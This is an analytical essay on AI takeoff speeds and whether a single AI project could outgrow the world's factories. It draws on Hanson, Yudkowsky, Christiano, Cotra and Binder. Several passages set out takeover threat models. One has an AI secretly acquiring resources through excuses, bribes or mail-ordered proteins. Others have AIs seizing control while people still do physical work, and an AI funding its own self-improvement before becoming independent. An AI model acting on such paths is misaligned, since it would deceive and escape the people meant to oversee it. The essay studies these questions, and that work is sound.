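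In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano, who revisited some of Hanson's old arguments. Alexander does not name the 1999 essay either. He adds that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

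Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this. Christiano's main claim was that earlier systems could have done practically the same things as a world-ending AI. If one AI could take off in a day, another could have taken off in a month years earlier. Yudkowsky answered that having 95 per cent of the technology often gives almost none of the effect. For example, nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used most of its ideas and had a tenth of its transactions. He thought that anyone who accepted Christiano's essay would also have accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008, and would since have been proved wrong by AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3.

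Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to a lack of competition. Small teams or single programmers had written the best Go programs before DeepMind arrived, so a large laboratory could leap ahead. He did not expect this to happen in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. In the same conversation he applied this reasoning to the chip maker Nvidia, which by his estimate was selling its processors at ten times their cost, and predicted that competitors would erode its lead. Five years later Nvidia still dominates the market, which suggests that heavy investment does not always close a gap quickly.

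Hanson's argument against isolation is separate from Christiano's argument against sudden jumps. Progress could be smooth and still stay mostly with one company, or it could come in jumps that everyone copied within a week.

### What language models showed

Hanson ended his 1999 essay by forecasting that software might be "collectively much smarter than people" long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test. But a single language model passed a Turing test first. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a program. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The conversations were short, but no community of specialised programs had become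 collectively much smarter than people by then.

Yudkowsky's toaster argument has held up better. The models that write computer code also translate, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, and firms generally make specialised products by adapting a general model. In a comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had repeated the pattern the post described, in which a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power beat many kinds of more specialised programs.

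Google researchers had published the design, called the transformer, in 2017, so others could use it. Nearly every major laboratory now uses some version of it, a convergence on a standard that Hanson expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. One of the proposals he listed as ways to avoid understanding intelligence was to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it, which is close to what the laboratories did.

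Both were partly right about content. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models come close enough to that recipe to weaken his claim. But he also said in the same exchange that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already know. Language models did this by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, without a hand-built database like the one he had admired in Cyc.

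Human writing also solved much of the problem of the two AIs and the apple. As Yudkowsky expected, models from different companies still cannot use each other's internal representations, but they can all process text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce hundreds of thousands of worked examples. It then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on these examples, which made the models much better at mathematics. Yudkowsky had foreseen part of this when he wrote that cheap computing would make it easier to share data and let each AI do its own learning, but he had not expected that so much skill could be transferred through the data.

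Yudkowsky has often said that events went further in his direction, and away from Hanson's, than he had dared to predict. That seems fair about how general AI systems are and how fast they improved. But it is wrong about how easily their abilities spread, and the case for a local takeoff depends on those abilities staying with one project.

### How far apart the laboratories are

Rival laboratories can reach the same result at almost the same time, even with unreleased models. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their AIs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each AI solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42.

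Neither company had yet released its model to the public, so neither could have achieved its result by copying the other's product. But this was one contest in one subject, so it is weak evidence of how close the companies were in other work, or have been since.

Companies keep their methods secret. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research, it said that publishing the material could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense only if other developers could use the material. Advances stay inside a laboratory today mostly because the company decides to hide them, and much less because of the incompatibility between minds that Yudkowsky described. Secrets also leak, as Hanson expected, through published work, shared suppliers, and staff who change jobs.

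The leader's advantage can vary even if the delay is fixed. Suppose each insight doubles a system's effectiveness, as in Hanson's calculation, and rivals learn of every insight three months late. The leader's advantage then depends on how many insights it finds in those three months.

| Time between insights | Insights found in three months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 | 2 times |
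| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| One week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

If research became much faster and the delay stayed the same, a gap that hardly matters now could become decisive. But the delay would probably shrink as well. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage, compares two projects to cars in a race. If the leader produces only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public work, that public work is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies most of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but both are moving so much faster that the second car covers it in far less time. Keeping a three-year lead would then be nearly as hard as stretching it to thirty years. A leader whose own AIs supplied most of its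 ideas would rely little on public work, so it could keep the same lead in time while the distance grew.

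## Whether an AI could do without the world's factories

A project that did all its own research would still need chips, buildings and electricity made by other people. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer and its software back to 1950. He guessed that no recipient, not even the Soviet Union, could use it to take over the world, because the computing industry depends on a supply chain of chip factories. But a nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough. This is the genie nanotechnology of Hanson's essay, which could make its own parts and the solar cells to power it. Its owner would not lack manufacturing capacity, but might still fail to design new devices fast enough.

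Factories also take time to build. When a laboratory makes a battery 50 per cent better, usually nothing follows the news story, because the battery turns out to be too expensive or too hard to manufacture. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a country could rebuild all its weapons around the new battery within minutes, the same story would cause a military crisis. The wait for factories gives rivals time to copy an idea before it changes the balance of power.

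Hanson expected machines to become self-sufficient gradually. A machine might come to make 25, 50, 90 and then 99 per cent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". If many countries were racing, the first to build machines that could copy themselves completely would face rivals whose machines nearly could, and who still had their old nuclear missiles. He also thought design would remain slow after manufacturing became easy. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want.

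### The last one per cent

Closure is the share of its own parts that a production system can make without imports. An example with invented numbers shows why the last few per cent matter. Suppose that a project can import enough parts each month for M complete machines. If its closure is c, each new machine needs only 1 − c of its parts from outside, so the imports are enough for M/(1 − c) machines. With M = 10:

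| Closure | New machines a month |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 100% | no limit from imports |

At 99 per cent closure, the same imports are enough for a hundred times as many machines, but they still limit how many the project can build each month. If each machine can build one copy a month, a project that starts with one machine has 1,024 after ten months. From then on it can add only 1,000 a month, so its growth changes from exponential to linear. The next doubling takes about one month, the one after that two months, and the next four.

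Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the same arithmetic to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and that by then somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks. The argument holds if displaced workers can do those tasks, but it is weaker if what remains is producing an advanced chip that only a few factories in the world can make.

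A project that sells its products can buy more imported parts as it grows, and its growth can stay exponential until it is buying a large share of the world's supply. After that, it can grow only as fast as its suppliers do.

### Does automation make production local?

In a comment on Hanson's post of the essay, Yudkowsky argued that a factory gains little from automating one step while people still control the others, because it can't run at full speed until every step is automated. Nanotechnology would involve so many operations that somebody would have to automate them all, just as chip makers had to make every transistor work without supervision. He expected this to happen gradually, with operators overseeing ever larger systems until, in some cases, they were no longer needed.

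Hanson agreed that automation would increase gradually, but said it need not make production local, because different groups might each automate the part they were best at and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky gave computing as a counterexample. A typical computer did its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialised ones, even though sending information costs almost nothing. Hanson thought computing and manufacturing were each probably well adapted to present conditions, and asked how anyone could know which way those conditions would change.

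Computing, the industry Yudkowsky used as his example, has changed in Hanson's direction, though it is only one industry. People now send their hardest computing tasks to AI models that run on specialised processors in distant data centres.

Hanson gave his economic reasons five days later in "Whither Manufacturing?". For bulk materials, a plant's output rises roughly with the volume of its equipment, while the cost of building and running the equipment rises with its surface area. Cost therefore grows as output to the power of two-thirds, so a plant with eight times the output costs only four times as much, which halves the cost of each unit. But small local plants save on transport, deliver faster, and can offer more variety, so where to make things depends on how these advantages compare with the savings from scale. Hanson mentioned forecasters in the 1970s who expected everyone to share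 a few big computers because computing was cheaper on them. They overlooked the trouble of sharing a machine, and people bought personal computers instead.

He added that manufacturers often do not know how they achieve their quality. That would make a factory hard to copy even with all the plans.

In the comments, Hanson argued that an AI will find it harder to secretly build what it needs to take over the world if manufacturing is less local. Yudkowsky thought that a clever enough AI could find excuses or pay bribes, and that it might need very little from outside, perhaps only a few proteins ordered by mail, since living cells already contain general-purpose molecular factories that copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except place a small order would have to know how to turn that order into an industry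 more powerful than the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky had warned that same week, in "Total Nano Domination", that self-replication isn't necessarily easy just because living things do it, since evolution builds it into everything. He had also criticised Drexler for assuming that faulty parts fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. His own story is open to the same doubt. If an AI had to find its mistakes by experiment, it would need equipment and time, and would leave more traces than a single order would.

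### What countries lose by cutting themselves off

Hanson's general claim is that self-sufficiency is expensive, and economists have measured the cost in a few countries that tried it. From December 1807 to March 1809, the United States banned nearly all its foreign trade to make Britain and France respect its shipping. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, found that the price of imported goods rose by about a third and the price of the main exports fell by 27 per cent. He put the cost at about 5 per cent of national output, compared with the 13 per cent that exports and shipping had earned before the ban. The loss was smaller than those earnings because some trade continued and because Americans began to make some of the manufactured goods they had been importing, though they could not replace coffee and tea this way.

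Japan did the reverse, opening to trade in the late 1850s after more than two centuries of isolation. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, calculated that trade would have raised Japanese income in the early 1850s by at most 8 or 9 per cent.

These numbers are smaller than we would expect if, as Hanson thinks, the worldwide division of labour made humanity rich. But they measure only the gain from exchanging goods that people already knew how to make. Bernhofen and Brown deliberately chose the years before Japan brought in foreign production technology, and the embargo Irwin studied lasted fourteen months. Hanson was describing a slower benefit when he wrote that specialists who work near each other are far better at improving their specialty.

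Newer models that let firms and markets adjust over time give much larger figures. Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?*, estimate gains of 25 to 30 per cent even for large and relatively closed economies such as the United States, Brazil and China, and of more than 100 per cent for several other countries. Ignoring tariffs, their formula for the long run is

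consumption with trade ÷ consumption without it = λ^(1/ε)

where λ is the share of spending that goes on home-made goods, and ε, a negative number, measures how strongly trade responds to its costs. If ε were −1, the ratio would be 1/λ. A country that made 80 per cent of what it bought would consume 1.25 times as much with trade as without, and one that made half would consume twice as much. Large economies lose less from isolation because they already contain most of the specialists they need.

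An AI company has hardly any of the world's factories. If a formula for countries' gains from trade also fitted companies, a company that made 1 per cent of what it used would be a hundred times better off with trade than without it, though it would be rash to apply the formula that way. The evidence supports Hanson on this point.

However, these figures all describe a loss of income at one point in time, whereas a takeoff depends on growth. If isolation cut a project's output by 99 per cent but the output still doubled every year, the project would recover the loss in less than seven years, while the world economy takes about fifteen years to double once. Hanson's argument therefore requires that isolation also slow a project's growth.

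### Robots that build robots

In his main calculation, Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that AI can do any human job and that robots and chips replace the workers. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. He finds that output could double about once a year without any new technology, or in well under two years when he allows for construction time.

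The economy grows more slowly today because a factory isn't worth building without workers to staff it. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out. An economy that could manufacture its workers could use far more investment. If it reinvested only half its output, it would still double every twenty months.

The start would be slower, since hardly any of the robots exist. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again.

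Hanson would probably not object to the speed, since he suggested in 2008 that the world economy might one day double in a month or less. Binder's economy is also as specialised as Hanson would want, with hundreds of industries that buy from one another and grow together. It contains few people, but it is the size of a country. A company with data centres but no mines, steelworks or machine-tool makers could not grow this way by itself.

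A country might be able to do without the rest of the world's factories. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Hanson's essay allows for either a country or a corporation as the starting point, and this calculation makes a country, probably a large one, much more plausible. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. They describe three phases, in which AIs first direct human workers, then run factories that copy themselves, and finally build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

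For growth to become that fast, the doublings have to speed up. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* uses how quickly costs fell as past industries gained experience to estimate that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, and something would have to stop the acceleration before then. One reader objected that a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to build its own replacement, panels included, which limits how fast it can copy itself however clever its designers are.

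Robot production is still small. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months and output of arms every eight years. If humanoid output kept doubling at that rate, it would pass 100 million a year in a little over six years, but Epoch AI warns against relying on a trend that starts from so few machines. It also looked at wartime mobilisations and similar surges in demand. In the most comparable cases, production grew only 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before.

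### AI without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a stricter test than fast growth. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their software. Later they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and keep power stations running. In January 2026, Cotra thought that AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and were more likely than not to do so within ten.

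The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will be able to do without people soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared forecasts, he put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and his median was fifty years. He had visited a firm whose simple pavement delivery robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the firm had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee expects robots to do 95 or 99 per cent of many jobs, but the closure problem would remain because people would still have to do the rest, often in awkward places such as crawl spaces or a mine in Chile.

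He also raised Hanson's point about manufacturers who do not know how they make their products. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies would have trained AIs on this unwritten knowledge by then, because automating chip production would be so profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. She agreed that AIs were still far from self-sufficiency, and guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs.

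In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided the path to self-sufficiency into three stages. Machines in an industry reach "adequacy" when they can make at least some progress without people, "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. No major industry has reached adequacy. Cotra expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years and supremacy about three years after that, with chip and power production following later. If she is right, an AI project would for a time need hardly any outside researchers but still need nearly all its outside suppliers.

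AI depends on a great many factories. Nvidia and Google design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory these chips use. Cotra describes TSMC as the bottleneck because it is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects.

Even the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is far from self-sufficient in data-centre hardware. It imports most of the high-tech hardware in its data centres, according to the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025). These imports began to surge in late 2023, and the government has chosen not to discourage them. The Cato Institute reports that President Trump exempted these goods from his general tariffs in 2025 and that they enter the country almost duty-free.

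### Buying first

None of this prevents a takeoff if the project can buy what it needs. In "Hard Takeoff", posted on the same day as "Whither Manufacturing?", Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might find a service with practically unlimited demand. It could then rent a huge amount of computing power, use half of it to earn the rent, and use the other half to improve itself. Such an AI would grow by depending completely on the world's factories.

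A project could take full advantage of trade while it was weak and become independent only when it was strong enough to bear the disadvantages. This possibility is a more serious difficulty for Hanson than nanotechnology, because his essay treats connection and isolation as alternatives. UberTool went wrong partly by keeping its best work off the market. An AI company that sells its products and spends the money on chips avoids this mistake.

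An AI might never need to become independent of the world's factories. Cotra points out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not survive either. But she adds that they might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. The gains from trade would give them a reason to keep the factories open, though they would not have to leave the present owners in charge.

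Buying also has limits. The suppliers sell to rivals too, and a project that wanted most of the world's advanced chips would drive up the price and attract attention. Governments can also step in. In 2026, the US government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Outsiders have this power over a project for as long as it needs them. Cotra's forecast suggests that could be only a few years after AI takes over its own research, while Lee's suggests it could be decades.
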